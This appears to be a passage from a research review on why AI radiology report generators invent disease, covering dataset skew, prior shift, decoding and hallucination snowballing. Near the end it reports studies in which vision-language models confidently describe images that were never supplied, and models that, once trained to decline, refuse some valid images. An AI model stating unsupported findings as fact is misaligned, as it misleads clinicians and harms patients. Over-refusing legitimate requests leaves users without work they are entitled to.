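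A real report can also count as normal or abnormal depending on how it is classified. *SemEnrich* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) reproduces a chest X-ray report with seven sentences in its findings section. Six describe normal anatomy or rule something out, and one notes calcium in the wall of the aorta. The report as a whole is still abnormal because it concludes that the patient has atherosclerosis. But the CheXpert labeller would probably mark it "No Finding", since none of the twelve abnormalities on its list covers a calcified aorta.

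Published counts differ for similar reasons. In *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression*, Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 90% of the tokens in radiology reports describe normal anatomy. They also estimate that 35–40% of the scans in CT-RATE, the chest CT collection they used, are normal. So 60–65% of the scans are abnormal, but only about 10% of the text describes anything abnormal. If the reports on normal scans mention no disease, then disease takes up about 16% of the text in reports on abnormal scans.

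Bumgardner and colleagues concluded that the reports contain too much normal text to train on, and they removed it for part of their model's training. But Gulluk and Gevaert think chest X-ray reports contain too few normal observations.

Gulluk and Gevaert also counted kinds of statement. They sorted the sentences from 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports by meaning into 836 groups, then had a language model label each group as normal or abnormal. It labelled 703 groups (84%) abnormal. As in the last row of the invented example, a group counts once however many reports contain it. The 84% therefore shows that radiologists describe disease in more ways than they describe health, but not that they mention disease more often.

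A corpus with mostly normal sentences can still teach a model to write mostly abnormal reports. Suppose a model ignores the image and makes each sentence abnormal with a probability of 15%, the share in the invented corpus. If the sentences are independent, only 27% of its eight-sentence reports will be free of disease (0.85⁸). In the corpus itself, 40% of the reports are free of disease, because the abnormal sentences cluster in the reports on sick patients. A report on a normal scan is wrong if even one sentence describes disease, so this model would be wrong on most normal scans.

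Most studies in the CheXpert collection are abnormal, a study being one examination with one or more images. But according to the counts that Irvin and colleagues published, none of the twelve abnormalities is positive in more than half of the studies. The most common, lung opacity, is positive in 49.4%, and pleural effusion is positive in 40.3%. The average study has about 1.8 positive findings out of twelve. In MIMIC-CXR, the average is about 1.2, based on the counts of Johnson and colleagues. A model that guessed the more common answer for each finding would therefore never report any of them.

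A rate below 50% can still be far too high. If 40% of the training reports mention an effusion but only 1% of a clinic's patients have one, the corpus over-represents effusions for that clinic by a factor of 40.

### Who was scanned

The table describes four public collections. The shares without findings come from Johnson and colleagues for MIMIC-CXR, Irvin and colleagues for CheXpert, and Bumgardner and colleagues for CT-RATE. The last column draws on *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to split reports into separate findings and grade the urgency of each. *RadMatch* counted a finding as significant if it needed at least follow-up or treatment, or if it answered an important question from the doctor.

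| Collection | Who was scanned | Studies without findings | Significant findings per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Emergency department patients in Boston, 2011–2016 | 33.0% | 2.9 |
| CheXpert | Inpatients and outpatients of Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 8.9% | 3.2 |
| IU X-Ray | Patients in Indiana | Most | 0.65 |
| CT-RATE | Patients who had a chest CT | 35–40% | 2.1 |

The last column covers only the reports that Corbière and colleagues used for testing, including just 62 from CheXpert. It also includes some statements that a problem is absent, such as "no pneumothorax" after an injury. These make up about half of the significant findings in IU X-Ray, so that dataset has only about one significant abnormality for every three reports.

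The figures for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert differ greatly, even though both rely on CheXpert's rules for labelling reports. A likely reason is that CheXpert's patients, who were treated at Stanford, were sicker. Tubes, pacemakers and other support devices appear in 56.4% of CheXpert studies but only 28.8% of MIMIC-CXR studies. Many of the patients with tubes would have been in intensive care and had repeated X-rays.

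Repeated scans also increase the share of disease in MIMIC-CXR because, as in the invented corpus, sicker patients contribute more reports. Johnson and colleagues included every chest X-ray from the period for patients admitted to the emergency department, about 3.5 studies per patient. They report that 68.4% of patients in the training portion had a finding, compared with 76.5% of studies.

The 76.5% of studies with a finding and the 33.0% without one add up to more than 100%, probably because a study that shows only a support device, such as a pacemaker, can count both as "No Finding" and as having a finding. The "No Finding" label is also unreliable, as the earlier comparison with a radiologist's readings showed, so the share of normal studies in this heavily used collection is uncertain.

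*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* gives a higher figure for MIMIC-CXR, 41.3% of training reports labelled "No Finding". It used CheXbert instead of CheXpert, which may account for some of the difference. It also counted 371,951 training reports, but the whole collection has only 227,835, so it seems to have counted each report once per image. Patients who can stand often have both front and side views taken, while bedside X-rays usually have only a front view, so counting images would give more weight to healthier patients.

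Two other large collections differ in how their scans were selected. *PadChest* (2019) contains 109,931 studies, all the available chest X-rays that 18 radiologists at a hospital in Alicante, Spain, reported between 2009 and 2017. Selection depended on who read the scan and did not require a visit to the emergency department. *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) contains 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 medical sites in the United States. That is about 1.5 studies per patient, compared with 2.9 in CheXpert by the counts in *ReXrank* (2024), a leaderboard for report generators. Long series of X-rays from intensive care should therefore make up a smaller share of ReXGradient-160K than of CheXpert.

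### Comparing a corpus with the patients a model will see

People in these collections usually had an X-ray or CT because a doctor was concerned about something. Screening programmes scan people who have no symptoms, for example to look for tuberculosis. Suppose 5% of a screening programme's scans show disease. Around 67% of the studies in MIMIC-CXR and 91% of those in CheXpert are not labelled "No Finding", so disease is about 13 times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in the programme, and about 18 times as common in CheXpert. Even IU X-Ray, where most studies are normal, could over-represent disease compared with a screening programme.

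MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert don't seem to over-represent enlarged hearts much compared with the patients in the Seoul emergency department where Lim and colleagues tested report generators. CT showed an enlarged heart in 75 of those 478 patients, or 15.7%. Radiologists' X-ray reports were positive for an enlarged heart in 17.2% of MIMIC-CXR studies and 12.3% of CheXpert studies, although the different methods make the comparison inexact. Yet one of the models, Lingshu, often reported an enlarged heart that wasn't there. If Lingshu learned from reports like those in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, corpus skew is unlikely to be the reason.

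On some benchmarks, the skew runs in the other direction. The MIMIC-CXR test set contains much more disease than the training set because Johnson and colleagues put into it all the studies of the patients in their disease-rich, hand-labelled sample. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* found "No Finding" in only 19.8% of the test reports, compared with 41.3% of the training reports. The training set therefore contains too little disease for a report generator that will be scored on the official test set.

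HalluCXR also over-represents disease. Only 18% of its scans are normal, compared with about a third of MIMIC-CXR as a whole. A model that predicted disease as often as it appears in MIMIC-CXR would have predicted it too rarely in this sample.

A corpus can cause fabrications without over-representing disease. Suppose that 67% of a hospital's scans are abnormal and that a model's training reports match this rate exactly. If the model ignores the image and reports disease 67% of the time, it will fabricate disease on 67% of the hospital's normal scans. If only 5% of the training reports contained disease, the same kind of model would fabricate it on 5% of the normal scans. For a model that ignores the image, the rate of fabrication on normal scans depends on how common disease is in the training reports, not on how common it is at the hospital.

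The first premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. A model could invent disease on normal scans because of the frequencies it learned, even if those frequencies were correct for the hospital. Skew matters more for the total number of errors. At a screening site, where nearly every scan is normal, a model with a high fabrication rate could make that error on nearly any patient, while in intensive care there are few normal scans to get wrong.

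### What radiologists leave out

Radiologists' choices about what to write can skew a corpus, as can the choice of patients. Radiologists often leave out normal observations they consider uninformative. The corpus can then contain few statements that a finding is absent, even when most patients don't have it.

*Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* measured how often reports explicitly say a condition is absent, and how this depends on the reason for the scan. For each condition, it took the MIMIC-CXR training reports that did not describe the condition as present or possible, and calculated how many explicitly said it was absent. It then compared reports whose indication mentioned the condition with those whose indication did not.

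| Condition | Ruled out when the indication mentions it | Ruled out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Pneumonia | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| Edema | 23.4% | 8.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Fracture | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 6.2% | 5.8% |

The difference was statistically significant for every condition in the table except an enlarged heart. When the indication didn't mention a fracture, only about three in a thousand reports without one stated that it was absent. Even when the indication mentioned a condition, most reports without it didn't state its absence.

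The effect on the text is clearer if we look only at reports that mention a finding. Johnson and colleagues ran two labellers on MIMIC-CXR and published how often both marked each finding as positive or negative. From their counts, we can calculate how often radiologists report a finding as present when they make a definite statement about it. This excludes uncertain statements and cases where the labellers disagreed.

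| Finding | Studies in which it is positive | Definite statements that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 19.8% | 98% |
| Lung opacity | 22.3% | 95% |
| Fracture | 1.7% | 81% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.2% | 71% |
| Pleural effusion | 23.3% | 66% |
| Edema | 11.6% | 51% |
| Pneumonia | 6.9% | 39% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.1% | 18% |

Fractures are rare in these studies, but when radiologists mention one, they usually report that it is present. A pneumothorax is more than twice as common as a fracture, but most definite statements about it rule it out. Doctors need to know quickly about a pneumothorax, so radiologists often report that there is none. A bias from omission would therefore be strong for some findings and weak or reversed for others.

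Labelling software makes many mistakes with statements that a finding is absent, but the pattern also appears in the 687 reports that a radiologist labelled by hand. In that sample, 98% of the definite statements about atelectasis were positive, compared with 83% for fractures and 18% for pneumothorax. The sample contained more disease than the full collection, so the close match between the two is partly luck. Still, the software alone can't explain the large differences between findings.

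Across all twelve abnormalities, about 64% of the definite statements in Johnson and colleagues' counts are positive, so by this measure disease dominates the reports. But most of these counts come from the impression, where radiologists concentrate on what matters most. MAIRA-2 and many other report generators learn to write the findings section, where the share of positive statements is probably lower because radiologists list more normal structures.

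Gulluk and Gevaert estimated how much normal text is missing from the findings section. Their program could add a normal statement to a report only if that statement had appeared in other reports alongside each kind of statement already present. It added at least one statement to 58.8% of the 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, and those reports gained an average of 1.2 sentences each. The most common additions were a normal heart size (22.0% of reports), no bone abnormalities (21.8%) and no effusion or pneumothorax (19.6%).

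These figures are a rough guide to what radiologists omit. No radiologist checked whether the added sentences were true of the patient, and a sentence can be consistent with the rest of a report but wrong about the image. The program could also add a normal observation only if it appeared often enough with the others in the reports, so it may have missed some omissions.

Radiologists also leave out disease, as Kobayashi and colleagues' re-reading of Stanford scans showed. These omissions make disease rarer in the reports than in the patients and partly offset the effect of the missing normal statements. The net effect again depends on the finding, since radiologists who skip an unchanged enlarged heart are unlikely to leave out a new pneumothorax.

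### Published figures and undisclosed training data

Some models learn about medical images from journal articles instead of hospital reports. PMC-15M, the collection used to train BiomedCLIP, contains about 15 million figures with their captions from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Many of the figures are charts or microscope images, but others are X-rays and CT scans.

These scans probably show disease more often than hospital scans do, because doctors write case reports about patients with an unusual or instructive condition and choose images that show it clearly. A normal scan may appear for comparison, but it is rarely the reason for publishing a case. The captions also tend to leave out normal findings. A hospital report on a patient with a tumour may describe the heart, ribs and pleura as normal, while a caption may mention only the tumour and the arrow that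 points to it.

This inference from how authors choose figures doesn't show how large the skew is. To measure it, researchers could have radiologists sort a random sample of the X-rays and CT scans in PMC-15M into normal and abnormal. The researchers would also need to count the captions that describe healthy anatomy, since a caption, like a report, can leave out the normal parts of an image.

Articles may give far more space to conditions that hospitals hardly ever see than to common ones such as a small effusion. A model that learned these frequencies should be especially prone to inventing rare diseases. In HalluCXR, however, the most common fabrications were ordinary hospital findings. The test can't show whether models are especially prone to inventing rare diseases, because it would have missed any that were not on the CheXpert list.

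Outsiders don't know which medical images GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and other commercial models were trained on, or what text came with those images. The training data could include journal figures, public collections of reports, teaching websites, or private hospital data, which would all be skewed differently. Even if a collection is public, a developer may not have used it. Researchers can get MIMIC-CXR for free, for example, but only after signing an agreement not to share the data.

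Even a full list of sources would not be enough to calculate the skew. Developers can show a model some sources more often than others, so a small collection may have a large influence. They can also remove duplicates, rewrite reports as questions and answers, or generate new text with another model. If they turn a report into questions only about the abnormalities it mentions, disease will make up a larger share of the training data than of the original report. If they add a question about every finding on a checklist, the data will contain many more statements that a finding is absent.

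The evidence for the first premise therefore comes from collections that may have little to do with the general-purpose models in HalluCXR.

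## How training frequencies become a model's expectations

Over-representation of disease in a corpus can lead a model to invent disease only if the model learns those frequencies and carries them into its reports. The training penalty gives a mathematical reason to expect the model to learn them. Whether a learned frequency then produces a false statement depends on how clear the image is and how the model selects its words.

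### Why training reproduces frequencies

Suppose a training set contains 100 scans that a model cannot tell apart, because all of them look slightly hazy at the base of the left lung. After the words "There is", 30 of the reports go on to describe an effusion and 70 go on to deny one. The model has to give all 100 scans the same probability of an effusion, q. Its average penalty is

−0.3 × ln(q) − 0.7 × ln(1 − q)

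The penalty is 0.76 if q is 10% and 0.69 if q is 50%. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q is exactly 30%. Training therefore pushes q towards 30%, the share of these reports that describe an effusion.

A model learns how often reports mention a finding among scans that look alike to it. If it gets nothing from the image, all scans look alike and it learns the rate for the whole corpus. If it can separate every effusion from every healthy lung, the overall rate has no influence. Most models fall between these extremes. The learned rate reflects how often radiologists write about a finding, which can differ from how often patients have it.

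Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model gives too much or too little probability to some group of responses, scaling that group's probabilities down or up would lower the penalty. A model that can make this adjustment should have no such mismatch left once it reaches the minimum penalty. Training should therefore leave it calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30% should turn out to be true.

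Later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The second premise is therefore best supported for report generators that learned only by predicting the next word. It is less well supported for commercial chat models and for report generators also trained with reinforcement learning.

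Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably reveal the probability it learned. In one test from *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a report generator's stated confidence was off by an average of 0.310 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it to state its confidence cut the error to 0.034.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a prior should combine with the evidence in an image. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The rule is:

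posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how common the finding is before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an image like this occurs among patients with the finding than among those without it. The posterior odds are the product of the two.

Suppose haziness at the lung base is three times as common on scans with an effusion (60%) as on scans without one (20%). Effusions appear on 30% of the training scans but only 3% of the scans at a clinic that uses the model. The table breaks down 1,000 scans from each source.

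| | Training data | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with an effusion | 300 | 30 |
| Hazy scans with an effusion | 180 | 18 |
| Scans without an effusion | 700 | 970 |
| Hazy scans without an effusion | 140 | 194 |
| Share of hazy scans with an effusion | 56% | 8.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers. In the training data, the posterior odds are 0.43 × 3 = 1.29, a probability of 56%. At the clinic, they are 0.031 × 3 = 0.093, a probability of 8.5%. A model that learned the training frequencies perfectly would still assign a probability of 56% to the clinic's hazy scans, because nothing in the image indicates that the clinic's patients are healthier.

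The prior matters much less when the image is clear:

| What the image favours | Probability with a 30% prior | Probability with a 3% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, 1,000 to 1 | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| Effusion, 30 to 1 | 92.8% | 48.1% |
| Effusion, 3 to 1 | 56.3% | 8.5% |
| Neither | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| No effusion, 3 to 1 | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| No effusion, 30 to 1 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

If the lungs are plainly clear and the model detects this, even a prior ten times too high leaves the probability of an effusion at around 1%. So a skewed corpus can't by itself explain why a model would report disease on an unmistakably normal scan. The model must also be extracting little information from the image or misinterpreting it.

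The row for an image that favours neither answer is a problem for the argument, because "no effusion" is still the better guess under a 30% prior. For an effusion to be more than 50% likely, the image has to favour it by more than 2.3 to 1 under the 30% prior, and by more than 32 to 1 under the 3% prior. The skew changes the more likely answer only for images between those two ratios, which look somewhat like disease.

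### Correcting for a new population

A change in how common a finding is, while its appearance stays the same, is called prior shift. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out a correction that doesn't require retraining the model. In odds form, the derivation takes two steps. Dividing the model's posterior odds by the prior odds in the training data gives the likelihood ratio. Since the finding looks the same in both places, that ratio also holds at the clinic, so multiplying it by the clinic's prior odds gives the right answer:

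corrected odds = model's odds × (clinic's prior odds ÷ training prior odds)

In the example, the factor in brackets is 0.031/0.43, or about 1/14, so the model's odds are about 14 times too high for every scan at the clinic. Dividing 1.29 by 14 gives odds of 0.093, which is again a probability of 8.5%.

Often nobody knows how common the finding is at the new site, so Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the model's outputs. Their procedure starts with the training prevalence, corrects the probability for every new case, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of cases from two classes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share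 gave 94.0% accuracy.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied 30 medical image classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans and colonoscopy images. The networks' probabilities generally became less accurate as the mix of classes moved away from the one in the development data. Recalibrating the probabilities with the expected prevalences kept this error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, was not enough because a change in prevalence moves all the odds in one direction. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, which makes a model more or less confident but leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

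Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the correction needs calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks don't usually provide. The correction also assumes that disease looks the same in both populations. But an effusion in intensive care may be large and accompanied by tubes, while one at an outpatient clinic may be barely visible. The likelihood ratio then changes along with the prior, and a single factor can't correct for both.

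Report generators are harder to correct than classifiers. A classifier gives one probability for an effusion, but a report generator spreads its probability over many possible reports, including some that never mention the pleura. Anyone correcting the probability of an effusion would first have to estimate it, for instance by generating many reports on the same scan and counting how many describe one.

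### From a probability to a statement

A report usually has to say whether there is an effusion, even if the model's probability is 56%. Decoding is the procedure that turns probabilities into text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature adjusts them. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier words. With two options, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which raises a probability of 56% to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

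Suppose one word decides whether the report describes an effusion. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so the model reports an effusion on every hazy scan, where its probability is 56%, and on none of the others, where it is about 18%. The table shows the results for 1,000 scans at the clinic, 30 of which have an effusion.

| Prior in the model | Decoding | Fabrications | Omissions |
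|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, from training | Greedy | 194 | 12 |
| 30%, from training | Sampling | 246 | 18 |
| 3%, corrected | Greedy | 0 | 30 |
| 3%, corrected | Sampling | 28 | 28 |

Greedy decoding exaggerates the model's tendency to report effusions on hazy scans, but it produces fewer fabrications overall than sampling, because sampling also invents effusions on scans where the model gives them a low probability. Correcting the prior removes most of the fabrications under either method. It also removes every true report of an effusion under greedy decoding, which always chooses "no effusion" at 91.5% over "effusion" at 8.5%. The correct prior reveals that haziness is too weak a sign to detect a rare finding.

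Decoding can exaggerate imbalances in training data outside medicine too. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) found that low temperatures and beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sentence, pushed translations towards whichever pronoun gender was more common in the training data. Researchers have also measured amplified biases in photo captions.

The most probable next word doesn't always lead to the more probable diagnosis. Suppose that after "There is" a model gives 44% to "no", 30% to "small" and 26% to "a", and that the last two both lead to an effusion. An effusion then has a total probability of 56%, but greedy decoding picks "no" because it is the most probable single word. Radiologists have many more ways to describe disease than health, so splits like this should favour normal statements. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* also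 warns that the single most probable text is often short, repetitive or bland, and the blandest radiology report is a normal one.

An example in *CCS* (2026) shows a model overstating one finding and missing others on the same MIMIC-CXR scan. The report produced by greedy decoding exaggerated the enlargement of the heart. A sampled report described clear lungs, although the radiologist had reported edema and an opacity.

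Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, provide stronger evidence that the decision rule matters. They sampled 32 reports per chest X-ray from each of 13 report generators, then used the samples and the image to estimate a probability for each of the 14 CheXpert entries. One of their rules set a separate threshold for each entry, aiming for a high average F1 while weighting rare and common findings equally.

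At first this rule was limited to combinations of findings that appeared in the sampled reports. When Zhao and colleagues used it to set each entry without that limit, the average number of positive entries per scan rose from 1.1 to 9.8 on IU X-Ray, where most studies are normal. Between 3.1% and 8.8% of the added positives were correct. For every generator, at least one threshold had fallen below one in a hundred million, so almost any scan would pass it. The scans, samples and estimated probabilities did not change, so the new false findings came entirely from the decision rule. On MIMIC-CXR, the same change raised the average only from 2.0 to 2.7.

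### How one false finding can lead to others

Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. In training reports, findings often occur together, such as an effusion and collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) beside it. Suppose 50% of the reports that describe an effusion also describe atelectasis, compared with 10% of the other reports. If a model wrongly writes "effusion" and the image provides no further evidence, it assigns atelectasis a probability of 50% instead of 10%.

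This inference is sound during training, because the word "effusion" came from a radiologist who had examined the scan. When the model generates a report, the word may be the model's own guess, but the model still treats it as equally good evidence about the patient. Too high a prior for effusion can then raise the probability of atelectasis as well.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named this effect in language models in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer questions and then explain their answers. Both models often supported a wrong answer with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

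Zhong, Feng and colleagues planted a false description of a photograph in a conversation, as though the model had written it, and then asked a question the model could answer by looking at the photograph (*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2024). LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 15.0%, and every other open model they tested lost at least 31 percentage points when told to answer in a word or phrase. GPT-4V fell only from 60.5% to 52.0%, so snowballing is not inevitable, and the result for these older models may exaggerate the problem in newer ones. A planted description is also a more severe error than a single wrong word in a report.

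*AnchorDiff* (Yu, Wang and Lu, 2026) and *DRRG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) attribute such errors in radiology to writing reports from left to right. Yu and colleagues found that disease terms cluster in the first half of generated reports, which they see as a sign that models follow a habitual order instead of the image, though the clustering may only reflect radiologists describing the lungs first. Both groups built diffusion models, which start with a fully masked report and fill in the words over many steps, in any order.

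A rough comparison gives no sign that writing in an order other than left to right prevents invented disease. On reports from the CheXpert collection, the model of Zhou and colleagues, which doesn't write from left to right, had a precision of 0.374, compared with 0.377 for the best left-to-right model. If left-to-right writing were a main source of fabrications, the Zhou model should have had the higher precision. It did have higher recall, 0.342 against 0.319. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and much else.

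The same mechanism can also help prevent invented disease on a normal scan. A model that begins a report with "The lungs are clear" is less likely to mention lung disease later, because few training reports do so after that sentence.

### How errors add up over a report

A model that falsely reports each of twelve findings 5% of the time would fabricate at least one on 46% of normal scans if its errors were independent. At 1% per finding, the figure is 11%. To keep 95% of normal reports free of fabrications, the model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4% per finding.

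Errors in real reports are unlikely to be independent. At a rate of 5% per finding, twelve false findings that always appeared together would spoil only 5% of normal reports, each of them badly, while twelve that never appeared together would spoil 60%. Snowballing therefore concentrates a given number of fabrications in fewer reports, although it can also increase the total.

A model can invent disease on a high share of normal scans without a strong bias towards any one disease, because errors on separate findings add up. Lim and colleagues measured specificities in Seoul that, if errors were independent, would imply at least one false finding among just four in 21% of radiologists' reports and 76% of MedGemma's on patients with none of the four. Those patients were often ill in other ways, so the rates for truly normal scans could be lower.

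### Errors on scans from the training population

Prior shift can't explain errors on test scans from the same population as the training data. A calibrated model has the right prior for those scans, and its mistakes come from images it can't read well enough.

R2Gen invented disease on 12 of 30 normal scans, even though the scans and its training reports both came from MIMIC-CXR. Disease is more common in the official test set than in the training set, and this difference, called prior shift, should, if anything, have led R2Gen to report too little disease on the test set as a whole.

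The frequencies R2Gen learned could still have contributed, since a disease's prevalence where a model is used doesn't change how often the model invents that disease on scans without it. In the worked example, the greedy model falsely reports an effusion on 20% of the scans without one in both populations, but it finds fewer real effusions at the clinic. It makes 140 false reports and 180 correct ones in the training population, compared with 194 false and only 18 correct at the clinic.

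Testing a model only on normal scans creates its own prior shift, because none of the test scans show disease. Even a model with a prior that exactly matches its hospital's disease rate will look biased towards disease, since the test excludes every case in which reporting disease would be correct. A fair test for a learned bias therefore needs to include diseased scans.

### When the training data are mostly negative

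If learned frequencies affect what a model reports, training data in which each disease is rare should produce the opposite error, missed disease. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained an image classifier on 7,200 chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 from the same collection. The most common of the 14 findings appeared on 17.5% of the test scans and the rarest on 0.2%. At the usual threshold of 50%, the classifier never reported 11 of the 14 findings.

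It had still learned something about all of them. An enlarged heart appeared on 2.7% of the scans, and the classifier rated a scan with one above a scan without one 83% of the time. But when a finding is that rare, what the image shows must be more than 36 times as likely with an enlarged heart as without one before the probability passes 50%, and no image met that threshold. The two findings it reported most readily, an effusion and an "infiltration" (a vague term for a hazy area in the lung), were also the two most common.

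Nagarajan and Venkatapathy attribute the silence to brief training and images of only 64 by 64 pixels, combined with the low prevalences. That fits Bayes' rule, under which probabilities stay close to the training frequencies when the images provide weak evidence. The mean squared error of the classifier's probabilities, known as the Brier score, was 0.0453, barely better than the 0.0472 of a program that ignores the image and always gives each finding's prevalence.

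MIRROR supports the premise that models learn frequencies, but it weakens the argument that a model will invent disease when it reads an image poorly. A model that can't read an image well will omit findings that were uncommon in its training data, and even in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, no abnormality is positive in more than half of the studies. The result may not apply to report generators, which choose words instead of comparing each finding with a threshold and learn from reports that don't mention many absent findings.

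Earlier work on ordinary image classifiers suggests that networks also absorb the class frequencies in skewed training data. In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2018, first released in 2017), Buda, Maki and Mazurowski trained networks on handwritten digits and photographs after removing most of the examples of some classes, then tested them on equal numbers of examples from each class. Dividing each output by that class's share of the training data, a simple form of the prior-shift correction, raised accuracy by partly removing the effect of those frequencies.

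The imbalance also made the networks worse at telling classes apart, and the correction could not fix this. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Buda and colleagues cut 900 classes to a hundredth of the size of the others. The score for separating classes, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from about 99 to 90. Part of that drop may come from having fewer photographs overall. But on the digits and the smaller photographs, repeating examples from the rare classes usually improved the score without adding new images, so the imbalance itself caused some of the harm.

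Normal scans are the rare class in a collection like CheXpert. A model trained on it may get too few of them to learn how much healthy chests vary, and may then mistake a harmless shadow for disease. Adjusting the prior would not fix that error, because the model would be misjudging the image itself.

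## What models write when the image tells them little

According to the third premise, learned frequencies determine what a model writes when the image only weakly guides the text. The most direct test is to remove the image and see whether the model still reports disease or defaults to a normal report, and experiments have produced both results.

### Ways to take the image away

Without the image, anything a report generator writes about the patient's anatomy comes from its language prior. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If an ideal model's prior for an effusion is 30%, it would describe an effusion in 30% of its sampled reports.

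Real models may behave differently, because their training examples come with matching images. As *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out, the training penalty therefore never applies to what a model writes when the image is missing. The model still produces text, but training has not pushed that text towards the frequencies in the corpus.

To test what a model writes without the patient's scan, researchers can send the question as text alone, use a black picture, substitute another patient's scan, or blank out the image input, as Bumgardner and colleagues did with their CT model. The effect of a black picture depends on how the model works. In one example from *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), the report generator RGRG, which locates anatomical regions and then writes about each, produced ten statements about a black image, compared with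 an average of 12.8 on real X-rays. RadCarve, the system the paper introduces, produced one, compared with an average of 5.6 on real X-rays. These counts don't show whether the statements described disease.

According to *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026), substituting another patient's scan is a cleaner test than blanking out the visual tokens. A model that has never seen blanked-out tokens may score lower because the input is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. A real scan from the wrong patient is a familiar kind of input but contains no information about the right one.

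The same paper measured how much its model gained from the correct scans. With the patient's scans and previous report, the model scored 0.384 for agreement with the radiologist's report. Replacing the scans with another patient's lowered the score to 0.345, so the correct scans contributed only about 10% of the original score. Another 26% came from the previous report. A radiologist's report on a different patient would score the remaining 64%, because reports are so similar to each other. When the model had no previous report, the correct scans added slightly more, 0.054 instead of 0.039.

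Blank and mismatched images can also have different effects on the same model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that, before being trained to decline, models gave unsupported answers for 45.0% to 88.2% of blank or mismatched images. The training cut this to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images, but still sometimes accepted a real image of the right kind in place of the one the question was about. They also began to refuse some valid images. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) also tests unrelated images separately from blank or noisy ones.

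### Why a missing image differs from a normal one

A normal scan is evidence of health and can bring the probability of an effusion close to zero. Without an image, the probability stays at the prior. A model could therefore invent disease freely when it has no image and still describe normal scans correctly.

A model that writes a normal report when it has no image may still invent disease on a healthy chest because it mistakes the shadow of a rib for a nodule. A test without an image would not reveal this error, since it comes from misreading the image.

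The correct output for a normal scan is a normal report, but for a missing image it is a statement that the image is missing. Describing a healthy chest without an image is therefore as much an error as describing a diseased one, though only the invented disease supports the argument about training reports.

A model's output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image it was given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives to the same question without the image. If the two match, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have used it and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway.

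### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from X-rays to paintings, and included "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers defined a mirage as an answer that described the nonexistent image without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5 judged which answers met this definition.

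All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The companies' consumer apps flagged missing images more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this advantage.

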